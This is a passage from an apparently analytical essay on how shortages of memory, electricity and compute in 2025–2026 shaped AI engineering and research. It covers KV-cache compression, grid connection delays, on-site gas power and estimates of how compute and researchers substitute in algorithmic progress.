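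Operators could already store the cache in 8 bits, which doubles its capacity with almost no loss of accuracy. The 4-bit version of TurboQuant holds at most 1.7 times as much as 8-bit storage. It also slows the model down, because the chip has to unpack the numbers before using them. In the Red Hat tests, servers produced text 20–34% more slowly with TurboQuant, while 8-bit storage did not slow them. Kurtić and colleagues recommend 8 bits as the default.

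AMD's engineers got better results after writing faster software for the method. In their simulation of 100 long conversations with agents, even an 8-bit cache overfilled the memory. The 4-bit cache fitted, and the typical wait for the first token fell from 13.9 seconds to 0.89 seconds. AMD sells AI chips and chose a task that suits the method, so this result is closer to a best case. On another test, with shorter prompts and longer replies, the 4-bit cache was 12% slower than the 8-bit cache.

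Other researchers had to change the method to get good results. AMD and *OScaR* (2026), which compares several compression methods, both left out the bias correction because it lowered accuracy. *AnchorKV* (2026) describes a reproduction that matched the published scores only by leaving the first two and last two layers uncompressed, which saves less memory. So the core of TurboQuant works, but in practice it makes the cache three to four times smaller, rather than the six times Google announced.

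vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, now offers TurboQuant as an option. Google did not publish a plan to use it in its products, according to TechInformed's *Google publishes TurboQuant to ease AI memory strain*.

### Did the price rise lead to the invention?

The rise in DRAM prices cannot have prompted TurboQuant, because Zandieh and colleagues posted their paper in April 2025, about half a year before prices rose sharply. In a bulletin five months after the paper, TrendForce still expected prices to fall. The announcement in March 2026 made the method famous when memory had already become expensive.

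TurboQuant's main ideas are older still. *Ablation, Statistical Inference, and Validation for KV-Cache Compression* (2026) lists three 2024 papers on quantising the cache, including the source of TurboQuant's bias correction. *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work* (2026) argues that TurboQuant's rounding step is a special case of an earlier method called EDEN. It finds that unbiased EDEN with 2 bits is often more accurate than bias-corrected TurboQuant with 3. Model designers had also been shrinking the cache by other means, such as DeepSeek's latent attention in 2024.

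Memory was already scarce in another sense, however, because each chip comes with a fixed amount of HBM, and operators who ran out had to buy another chip or make users wait. HBM was also expensive before the general price rise, costing more than four times as much as ordinary server memory in the second quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). Zandieh and colleagues describe the cache as a significant bottleneck, so their work fits Rosenberg's account, in which engineers concentrate on whatever limits the process they already run.

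The case that the price rise sped up adoption is stronger. In *TurboQuant*, Kaitchup (2026) counted "well over 100 methods" for compressing the cache, all with better trade-offs than the ones in use, yet most programs for running models had not implemented them. vLLM's main version offered only 8-bit storage. Within months of Google's announcement, it had four versions of TurboQuant, and AMD had rewritten the software to run several times faster. Publicity from Google and the growing use of agents probably sped up adoption too.

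It is harder to tell whether the price also led to new inventions. Comparing the share of language model papers that were about cache compression before and after October 2025 would be a fairer test than looking at one famous method. Even this comparison would take time to become informative, since a research project that began in early 2026 may take a year or more to produce a paper.

### Other ways to save memory

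An operator can move the caches of idle conversations out of HBM and bring them back when the user returns. At AMD, Rana, Bao and colleagues combined this with TurboQuant in *4-bit KV Caching in LMCache* (2026), storing compressed caches in the server's ordinary DRAM. Eastmoney's *Rising Memory Prices Force a Technical "Revolution"* (August 2026) reported that Nvidia had announced CMX, a separate layer of shared storage that takes some of the cache out of HBM, and that Microsoft had developed IndexMem, which compresses the less important data. Eastmoney found no sign that companies were using these technologies, or TurboQuant, on a large scale.

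Eastmoney attributes all of them to expensive memory. That may be true of the software, but Nvidia presented CMX in March 2026, less than half a year after prices began rising sharply. Designing such a system usually takes longer, so the work probably began before the price rise.

Moving the cache to other types of memory also shifts the shortage to them, so a substitute that is cheap when a few companies use it may become more expensive once the whole industry does. Ordinary DRAM had become expensive, and flash storage, the next cheaper option, was also running short. TrendForce (2026) attributed a second-quarter flash shortage partly to AI servers, and the five largest suppliers' revenue rose 77% that quarter. Cloud companies' demand for flash drives was on course to grow by more than 80% in 2026.

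Memory pooling lets several servers share a bank of DRAM, so that one can use what another leaves idle, but the shared memory is much slower than HBM. Some companies avoid HBM by building memory into the processor. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer with 44 gigabytes of built-in memory, while Groq's first chips have about 230 megabytes each. Such memory is extremely fast but needs far more silicon per bit. Storing a model of 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each would take about 300 of Groq's chips. Both companies had chips on the market years before the shortage, so the price rise did not prompt these designs either.

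Nvidia has considered using less HBM in each chip. According to ITHome, the company may reduce the stacks on its planned Rubin Ultra chip from 12 layers to 8. Each chip would have a third less memory, but the same supply of DRAM would be enough for 50% more chips. Memory in the shorter stacks would cost 10–20% more per bit.

### The rebound argument

Compression may not reduce demand for memory even if it works perfectly. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper steam power found more uses. The developers of vLLM describe an equivalent effect for memory, in which halving the size of the cache lets an operator serve more users at once, or allow longer conversations, on the same hardware.

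Suppose the cache accounts for 40% of the cost of a conversation, and a new method halves its size. The conversation becomes 20% cheaper. Total demand for memory will still fall unless the lower price leads people to hold at least twice as many conversations, or much longer ones, which would be a very strong response to a 20% price cut. But if the operator has been turning users away because its memory is full, it can fill the freed space immediately, and its use of memory won't fall.

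The second situation seems closer to 2026, when cloud companies could not get all the memory they ordered. In October, ITHome still listed longer conversations and growing caches among the causes of rising prices. This suggests that operators had plenty of uses for any memory they could save, but it isn't evidence that compression caused a rebound, since few operators had adopted the stronger methods by then.

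A rebound mostly helps AI progress. The same memory supports more or longer conversations, and it can also help with training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to write huge numbers of long attempts. Memory may still stay expensive, so a high price after an invention does not show that the invention failed, only that efficiency has not ended the shortage.

This argument complicates the theory of induced innovation. If compression makes operators willing to buy more memory at the same price, it has raised the marginal product of memory, and by Acemoglu's theorem a memory shortage will discourage inventors from developing compression for sale. Compression lowers the marginal product only if σ is below 1 − s, where s is now memory's share of costs. The brokerage iM Securities, cited by Eastmoney, estimated that memory's share of capital spending at the 15 largest technology companies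 rose from 15% in 2025 to 37% in 2026. If that share approximates s, the threshold for σ fell from 0.85 to 0.63. The rising share suggests that σ is below 1, but not how far below, so the theory doesn't clearly predict whether the shortage will encourage or discourage research on compression.

### Where AI companies got their memory

AI progress did not visibly slow during the first part of the shortage. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising between August 2025 and June 2026, although DRAM prices nearly tripled between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. New compression methods can't explain much of this, since operators had barely begun to use them.

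AI companies coped with the memory shortage mostly by outbidding other buyers. TrendForce found that cloud companies accepted higher prices to secure their supplies, which forced other buyers to pay more too. By the third quarter of 2026, phone and PC makers were close to the highest prices they could afford. Phone production shrank, PC brands put smaller drives in their main models, and memory makers moved more of their capacity to servers. AI companies therefore got more memory, although the world's total supply grew little.

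Outbidding other buyers was expensive. If a company's budget stays the same while memory's share rises from 15% to 37%, it has 26% less to spend on everything else, including processors. Budgets grew quickly in 2026, so spending on processors may not have fallen, but the growth was becoming harder to fund. Eastmoney reports that in the second quarter Alphabet, Google's parent company, had negative free cash flow for the first time, and that it borrowed about $25 billion in August. AI companies also can't meet their needs indefinitely by outbidding phone and PC makers, which have only so much memory to give up.

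## Electricity for data centres

AI companies that needed more memory in 2026 could outbid phone makers for it. Money is less help in getting electricity sooner, because a company willing to pay almost any price may still wait years for a grid connection. According to Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), the chips in a leading data centre cost about ten times as much as its power. At that ratio, tripling the price of power would raise the combined cost of chips and power by only 18%.

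Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* argues that the United States has a backlog in connecting new sites to the grid, not an overall shortage of energy. Grid operators have to study how each new data centre or power plant will change the flow of power, and whether the grid needs upgrades, before they connect it. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005, and the wait later grew to 55 months.

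### Prices, queues and the Texas pause

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., including northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. It holds capacity auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. In July 2024 the auction price jumped from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt per day. Stricter rules on how much each plant counts towards reliable supply caused part of the increase, but demand from data centres has kept prices high since.

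| Auction | Year of supply | Price per MW per day | Estimated price without the cap | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2025/26 | $269.92 | no cap | none |
| July 2025 | 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | none |
| December 2025 | 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | about 6,500 MW |
| July 2026 | 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | 6,831 MW |

The prices come from PJM (2025) and PJM (2026), and the estimates of prices without a cap come from OPIS's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time*. The cap kept most of the rise after 2024 out of the market price, so the market price understates the scarcity.

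High prices have brought little new supply so far. The July 2026 auction attracted about 525 MW from new plants and upgrades, roughly half of what one very large data centre needs. The auction before it attracted 774 MW, according to Utility Dive. The cap may have discouraged some builders, but construction time is probably the larger obstacle. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a new gas plant takes at least four years, because turbines and large transformers each take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months.

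Turbine makers' order books show the same delay. GE Vernova had orders and reservations for 62 gigawatts (GW) of gas turbines in October 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) and 122 GW a year later (Zonebourse, *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats*, 2026). That is about six years of production at 20 GW a year, the rate the company had planned to reach by then. Jaffe (2026) reports that GE Vernova's deliveries now extend to 2031, and that Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi have backlogs of 69 GW and 35 GW. In late 2025 GE Vernova's chief executive told investors he did not yet see a case for expanding beyond 20 GW a year (Utility Dive), but by December the company was aiming for 24 GW a year by 2028.

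Queues for grid connection exaggerate the shortage, because developers often apply to several utilities at once. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) puts total requests to American utilities at about 1,000 GW. In mid-2024 the Ohio utility AEP had requests for 35 GW, but applicants for 68% of that capacity had not secured any land.

By August 2026, large users in Texas had asked for 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand. About 90% of the requests came from data centres. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres until they had audited the projects' use of power and water, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). ERCOT, the state's grid operator, also postponed a study that would have allocated power to the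 first batch of projects under a new process.

The order exempted data centres that bring their own power (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*). But an on-site gas plant needs an air permit, and in September Abbott paused environmental permits for data centres too. The state resumed permit reviews in November (La Nación, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium on new data centres. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December (KEDT, *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*, 2026), so at the start of that month developers still didn't know when they could connect.

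### What a year's delay costs

The shadow price of electricity is far above its market price when a data centre lacks only power. Suppose a company has built a 1 GW data centre for $30 billion, including $20 billion for chips and other computing equipment, and grid power costs $50 per megawatt-hour.

1. Running for a year takes 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which cost $438 million.
2. If the price of power triples, the company pays an extra $876 million a year.
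3. If the company waits a year for a connection, it loses the revenue, which Pandey and colleagues put at $10–12 billion per gigawatt. Taking $11 billion and subtracting the power it did not have to buy leaves a loss of about $10.6 billion.

A year's delay therefore costs the company about 12 times as much as tripling the electricity price would add to that year's power bill. Other running costs aside, the company would be better off paying up to about $1,250 per megawatt-hour that year, 25 times the grid price, than staying idle.

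This overstates the loss if the company can run the same chips for an extra year at the end of their life. A lower estimate counts only depreciation and interest. If the equipment stays useful for five years whether or not it runs, a year's delay loses $4 billion of its value, and interest at 8% on $30 billion adds $2.4 billion. The $6.4 billion total is still about seven times the extra $876 million, though a company that can postpone its chip order loses less.

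Pandey and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which sells research to companies in this industry, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact revenue figure. If revenue were a fifth of that, a year's delay would still cost about twice as much as tripling the price of power would add to the year's bill. A later SemiAnalysis article, *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, reports much higher values, with buyers paying up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year for large amounts of computing power at short notice.

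The example also explains why PJM's prices have done little to discourage data centres. Capacity for a 1 GW site costs about $119 million a year at the latest capped price, and would cost $202 million without the cap. Both amounts are less than 2% of the assumed revenue.

### New supply and known techniques

Generating power on site, or "behind the meter", has been the quickest way to avoid the wait for a grid connection. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 AI chips in four months, using truck-mounted gas turbines and engines. Other developers followed with turbines derived from jet engines and with the kind of engines used in cruise ships. Pandey and colleagues put the cost of either at $1,700–2,000 per kilowatt, or up to $2 billion for 1 GW, excluding spare units. Jet-derived turbines can be installed in two to four weeks, but delivery takes 18 to 36 months, so some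 developers rent equipment or buy it used.

Developers have announced much more of this capacity than they have built. In March 2026 about 2 GW of on-site gas power was running at data centres worldwide, while developers had plans for 114 GW, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). For comparison, AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* forecasts 13 GW by the end of 2027 if every project with a signed tenant is on time, but perhaps only 5 GW if many are late. Nebius, which supplies computing power to Microsoft, has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant in New Jersey. Most of the computing power in the two companies' $17.4 billion contract depends on that plant.

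Later forecasts differ even more. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028, and equipment sales to pass 50 GW a year by 2029. Haubert's *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (2026) reports a forecast of 22.5 GW for all of 2026 to 2030. Part of the gap comes from different views of total demand, and part probably comes from the spare generators that a site without a grid connection needs. Large orders have continued. SemiAnalysis' *What Is So Hard About Behind-the-Meter* (2026) counts more than 5 GW of contracts signed by Microsoft in 2026 and a 930 MW project at Google, which had long been reluctant to use on-site gas.

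Nearly all of this is new supply from machines that were already on sale. The closest thing to an invention comes from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that adapted its engine technology for power generation and announced a contract for 1.2 GW of turbines.

Batteries are also a known technique, and US developers are adding more than 20 GW of grid storage a year. In March 2026 Michigan regulators approved nearly 1.4 GW of storage contracts to help power an Oracle data centre, according to S&P Global (2026). Batteries can cover short peaks in demand and smooth the rapid swings in a training run's power use, but each addition to the grid helps less than the one before. Once a region has enough four-hour batteries to cover a four-hour peak, the remaining risk is a longer shortage, which another four-hour battery does little to prevent.

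Developers can also build elsewhere. xAI chose a site near the border of Tennessee and Mississippi, and when Tennessee could not approve a power plant in time, Mississippi did. The Texas pause did not cover El Paso, which is outside ERCOT's grid. Moving can save a project years, but it helps less as other regions use up their spare capacity. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that the American grid's total spare capacity will fall below zero by 2027, after subtracting the reserves operators must keep.

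Flexible data centres could run on the grid's spare capacity by using less power when demand peaks. Utilities build enough plants and lines for the hottest or coldest days, so much of the system is idle for the rest of the year. According to Epoch AI, researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the American grid could take about 76 GW of new load if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, and 126 GW if they cut it by 1%. For a data centre, the smaller cut equals 22 hours of use at full power, or a reduction of about a quarter over about 85 hours a year.

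This estimate is compatible with a grid that has no spare capacity, because Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count load that runs at full power through the peak. Flexible load looks very cheap compared with waiting, since losing 0.25% of $11 billion costs about $28 million a year. Some developers already accept much more lost time. Many of Meta's AI data centres, for example, are designed to be available 99% of the time, which allows for 88 hours of downtime a year.

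Yet flexible load was still small in scale by late 2026. Google had agreed to cut its use at peak times in Indiana and Tennessee. In a test in Phoenix in 2025, the start-up Emerald AI reduced the power use of 256 chips by 25% for three hours. PJM was preparing rules that would let large users connect sooner if they accepted cuts, after data-centre companies objected to an earlier version. The Duke estimate may also be too optimistic, since local lines can be full even when power plants have spare capacity, and Epoch AI notes that nobody has tried demand reduction on anything like this scale.

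### More computation per watt

The invention that would help most is a chip that does more computation with the same power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so its efficiency doubles roughly every two years. Efficiency was improving long before the shortage. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found in 2011 that the computation computers could do per unit of electricity had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s. Until about 2005, smaller transistors also needed less voltage, so chipmakers could put more of them on a chip without using more power. Since then, chipmakers have had to work harder for each gain in efficiency.

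There is no clear sign that the power shortage has made chips' energy efficiency improve faster. The recent rate of 40% a year is slower than Koomey's long-run average, though he studied general computers rather than AI chips, and a single average can't show a change in the last year or two. Designing a chip usually takes two years or more, so engineers had probably settled much of the design for chips on sale in 2026 before electricity prices jumped.

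Efficiency would have to improve much faster to make up for slower growth in power supply. Since mid-2024, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold a year). With chip efficiency improving 1.4-fold a year, the largest site's computing capacity grows about 3.2-fold a year. If power grew only 1.5-fold a year, chips would have to become 2.1 times as efficient every year to maintain that pace. More efficient chips alone would not be enough, because chips use only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre.

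Under Kennedy's theory of cost shares, the amount of research to expect on saving electricity depends on how electricity is priced. At market prices, electricity is such a small part of the cost of computing that inventors have little reason to save it. But a company with a fixed grid connection can add computing capacity only by getting more from each watt, so it will pay for efficiency according to the shadow price, which is what extra power would be worth to it. Chip designers should therefore have a much stronger incentive to improve efficiency than they would at market prices, as long as their customers expect the waits for grid connections to last.

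### Several sites, new reactors and orbit

Training one model across several data centres lets a developer combine spare power in different places, though it doesn't save electricity. Communication between the sites can be slow, because in ordinary training the chips combine their changes to the model after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, that means sending 2 terabytes, which takes 16 seconds over a link that carries a terabit per second. Developers can install faster links or exchange data less often. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each site take hundreds of steps before it shares its results.

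Epoch AI has described how a 10 GW training run could work across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. It expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first, so the method may not matter much until near the end of the decade. Google had already trained its first Gemini model across more than one data centre in 2023.

Pandey and colleagues expected on-site nuclear reactors and other alternatives to gas to add little new power before about the end of 2028. In October 2024 Google agreed to buy up to 500 MW from a new type of reactor designed by Kairos Power, with the first due in 2030 and the rest by 2035. Advanced geothermal plants may come sooner, since several start-ups have promised hundreds of megawatts by 2028. Epoch AI thinks 40 GW of advanced geothermal is plausible by 2035.

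A data centre in orbit would need neither a grid connection nor a local power permit, and in the right orbit its solar panels would be in almost constant sunlight. However, it would have to radiate away all its heat, since there is no air or water to carry it off. At 27 °C, an ideal flat radiator sheds about 900 watts per square metre from its two faces, so a 1 GW site would need more than a square kilometre of radiators. The start-up Starcloud put one Nvidia H100 into orbit in November 2025. Google plans two test satellites for early 2027, but doesn't expect launch costs to fall far enough to make orbital data centres competitive until the mid-2030s.

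### Can money remove the constraint?

Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company was short of power rather than chips, and that chips would sit idle without buildings ready to run them, according to ruima's *AI's bottleneck is power*. CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* warns that power could limit American innovation, partly because faster chips now demand more of the systems around them. These warnings fit the turbine backlogs and PJM's shortfalls, but companies may also have reasons to emphasise the problem. A speaker on Latitude Media's *Who benefits from the AI power bottleneck* considers power a real bottleneck but says it could become "a comfortable scapegoat" if AI disappoints.

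Epoch AI argues that companies can pay to get round the power shortage, and that the shortage will delay construction by months rather than years. It assumes that American AI data centres will need 100 GW by 2030. Turbine makers' plans imply more than 200 GW of new gas turbines worldwide by then, solar power could reliably supply about 40 GW, and flexible load could free up tens of gigawatts more. Many of the turbines are for other customers, but Epoch AI thinks AI companies could buy some of those orders. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who are more pessimistic about the grid, agree that developers have got round the turbine shortage more easily than many people feared.

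The growth of the largest sites supports Epoch AI's view. In September 2026, the power capacity of the largest data centre was still doubling every ten months, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest projects go from empty land to operation in under two years. However, according to Pandey and colleagues, the large data centres that opened in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush, which weakens this evidence. If capacity is forecast to double every ten months, a six-month delay in opening the largest site would leave it about a third below the forecast.

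Epoch AI is probably right about the problems that money can solve. The cost-of-delay example shows that AI companies can afford to outbid almost any other buyer of turbines or electricity. But the Texas pause shows that the other buyers, who are also voters, can get the government to refuse connections. A developer can't buy a permit that the state has stopped issuing, but can still take the project somewhere else.

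### Which links the case can test

Work on chip efficiency, multi-site training and small reactors began before the price jump of 2024, so the shortage may have sped it up but did not start it. Data centres in orbit fit the induced-innovation hypothesis better, because companies began building hardware for them mainly after power became scarce. However, European researchers were already studying the idea by 2023 as a way to cut emissions, and orbit is the option furthest from supplying useful amounts of power. A fairer test of whether the shortage redirected research would compare the share of patents or papers on energy-efficient computing before and after 2024, as Popp did for energy patents around the oil shocks.

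Electricity for data centres offers better evidence about adoption than about invention. On-site gas works, and developers turned to it within about a year of finding that the grid was too slow. A forecaster who expected developers to find more power would have been right so far, though invention had little to do with it.

It will become clearer in 2027 and 2028 whether substitutes can keep AI progress on its trend. By then, new data centres will depend on power that developers secured after the rush for electricity began, and few of the turbines they ordered in 2026 will have arrived. If growth continues through those years, the next question will be how much came from more efficient computing and how much from burning more gas.

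## When the scarce input is also what research needs

A shortage of cotton did not stop British engineers from designing better gins, and engineers can design a more efficient chip while data centres wait for power. Compute is different, because AI researchers need compute to find ways of saving it. They test an idea for a better algorithm by training models with and without it, often many times. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training runs of models it released, and the other 90% for experiments. A compute shortage may therefore slow the research that could relieve it.

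### Researchers and experiments in one equation

How much it slows depends on whether researchers can make up for missing experiments, for instance by choosing more carefully which ones to run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat research effort F as a combination of experimental compute E and researchers L:

F = (γ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

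Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. The efficiency of algorithms, A, improves as in the time-horizon model of Whitfill and colleagues, except that F takes the place of experimental compute:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × F^λ

Suppose compute and researchers have equal weight, β and λ are both 1, and compute, researchers and algorithmic efficiency have all been doubling every year. Compute then stops growing, while the number of researchers keeps doubling. Effort is 2 / (1/E + 1/L) when σ is 0.5, and ((√E + √L) / 2)² when σ is 2. The table sets every quantity to 1 at the moment compute stops growing.

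| Years later | Researchers | Effort, σ = 0.5 | Effort, σ = 2 | Algorithms, σ = 0.5 | Algorithms, σ = 2 | Algorithms if compute had kept doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.46 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.78 | 3.66 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.94 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 14.3 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.00 | 272 | 13.5 | 290 | 1,024 |

When σ is 0.5, effort can never more than double, however many researchers join. Algorithms keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. When σ is 2, algorithms return to nearly their old rate of growth but end up about two years behind where they would have been. The two cases are almost identical after one year, so early data on a compute shortage would be little help in telling which one applies. The table leaves out the direct loss from training models on less compute than they would have had on trend.

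### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a laboratory minimizes the cost of its research, σ can be inferred from how much compute per researcher rises when researchers become more expensive relative to compute. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that compute and researchers can easily substitute for each other.

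They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of its largest models, which is research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. In the theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. A laboratory gives each researcher ten times as much compute, and its largest model also takes ten times as much compute to train. Researchers are now twice as expensive relative to compute, so the tenfold increase in compute per researcher makes σ appear to be about 3.3. But an experiment at the scale of the largest model now costs five times as much, and the laboratory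 still runs as many per researcher as before, so σ is zero when compute is measured in such experiments.

The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every laboratory in every year. The result would not change much if the ratio were higher or lower, but it would if the ratio changed over time. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong, because fixing the ratio also fixes the number of large experiments. The first estimate is fragile too. It drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1, with a different calculation of compute prices.

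The choice between the two versions depends on whether small experiments show how an algorithm will perform in a large model. If they do, researchers can get by with little compute. Otherwise, each test needs more compute as models grow.

### The compute behind known innovations

Many useful ideas came from small experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used in the experiments that introduced each one. Either a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or a limit of eight H100 chips would still have allowed about half of them.

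The most important innovation on the list, the transformer, took little computation to develop. Researchers at Google developed this design, which is behind nearly all current language models, in 2017 on a single machine with eight chips. Their experiments took about a millionth of the computation that Meta later used to train its largest Llama 3 model. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they do the same arithmetic faster and researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some of the nine still needed many chips for a short time.

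Barnett counts only the experiments in published papers about ideas that worked, so finding those ideas took more compute than he counts. He also leaves out later tests at larger scale. But researchers under a compute cap would have used their compute more carefully and might have looked for different ideas.

A fixed compute budget would become more restrictive if past trends continued. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the requirement rose 2.5-fold a year. Half of the innovations may also account for more or less than half of the progress, since some saved far more compute than others.

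Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, separated compute-independent advances, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large models. They used published results to estimate the factor by which each advance reduces the compute needed for the same performance. They then tested some of them in models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A factor below 1 in these tests means that the advance made training less efficient.

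| Advance | Type | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (heads share keys and values) | Dependent | about 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
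| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps training stable) | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |

The published results suggest that progress would continue if compute stopped growing, but without the kind of advance that has brought the largest gains. The experiments support this less clearly. Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and a faster way of computing attention together gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one, although compute-independent advances should help about equally at both scales. The figures just below 1 are also doubtful, because both attention techniques reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which under the study's definition should give a gain of at least 1.

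### Gains that grow with scale

Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the algorithms responsible. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer, one at a time and then together. Multiplying the separate gains suggested a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, but the measured total was 7.9-fold because the improvements partly overlapped. Adding generous estimates for techniques they did not test still left the gain at small scale below 100-fold.

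They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each type:

L − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They extrapolate this advantage to about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. A transformer without the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, so those improvements reduced the compute needed by a similar factor at every scale.

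The extrapolation gives a total gain of 3,360 times for 2023. The change from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352. The Chinchilla finding about how to divide compute between parameters and text, which also matters more in large models, contributes a further factor of 3.7. Together, the two make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The share of the gain that comes from the two scale-dependent changes is more reliable than the total gain. The 2023 total assumes that the curves hold at tens of thousands of times more compute than the experiments used. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the measured results at small scale. Researchers have also tuned transformers far more than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Those two changes still account for most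 of the gain across the alternatives that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

If they are right, part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress results from compute growth. A series of ever larger transformers with mixture of experts appears to become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer. If compute stopped growing, developers would keep the gains they already had, but the 63% annual improvement would stop. They would also find it harder to recognise another advance like the transformer, since its advantage might not be noticeable in a small experiment.

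Cunningham and colleagues reply with an argument from the theory of induced innovation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because growing compute made such algorithms worth finding. A lasting shortage would give them a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Acemoglu's theorem supports this argument, since a shortage discourages methods that make extra compute more valuable. This is a good reason not to project the past pattern onto a world with fixed compute. But the argument concerns only the direction of research, and nobody has shown that algorithms for small runs can improve as quickly as algorithms for large ones did.

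### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.5-fold to 60-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a total gain of less than 100-fold at small scale from 2012 to 2023, which implies at most about 1.5-fold a year, and their extrapolation for the largest models gives 2.1-fold a year. Ho and colleagues estimated about threefold for pretraining. For all methods together, Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold, and a 2026 estimate by Ho is tenfold. Other estimates are sixfold and 16- to 60-fold.

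Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Estimates for pretraining leave out reinforcement learning, and one calculation that Gundlach and colleagues cite equates the switch to reasoning models with a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Some estimates include better training data, and others try to exclude it. Estimates based on developers who follow the leaders tend to be higher, since followers can copy methods and distil stronger models. Researchers also often have to guess the training compute of models released since 2024.

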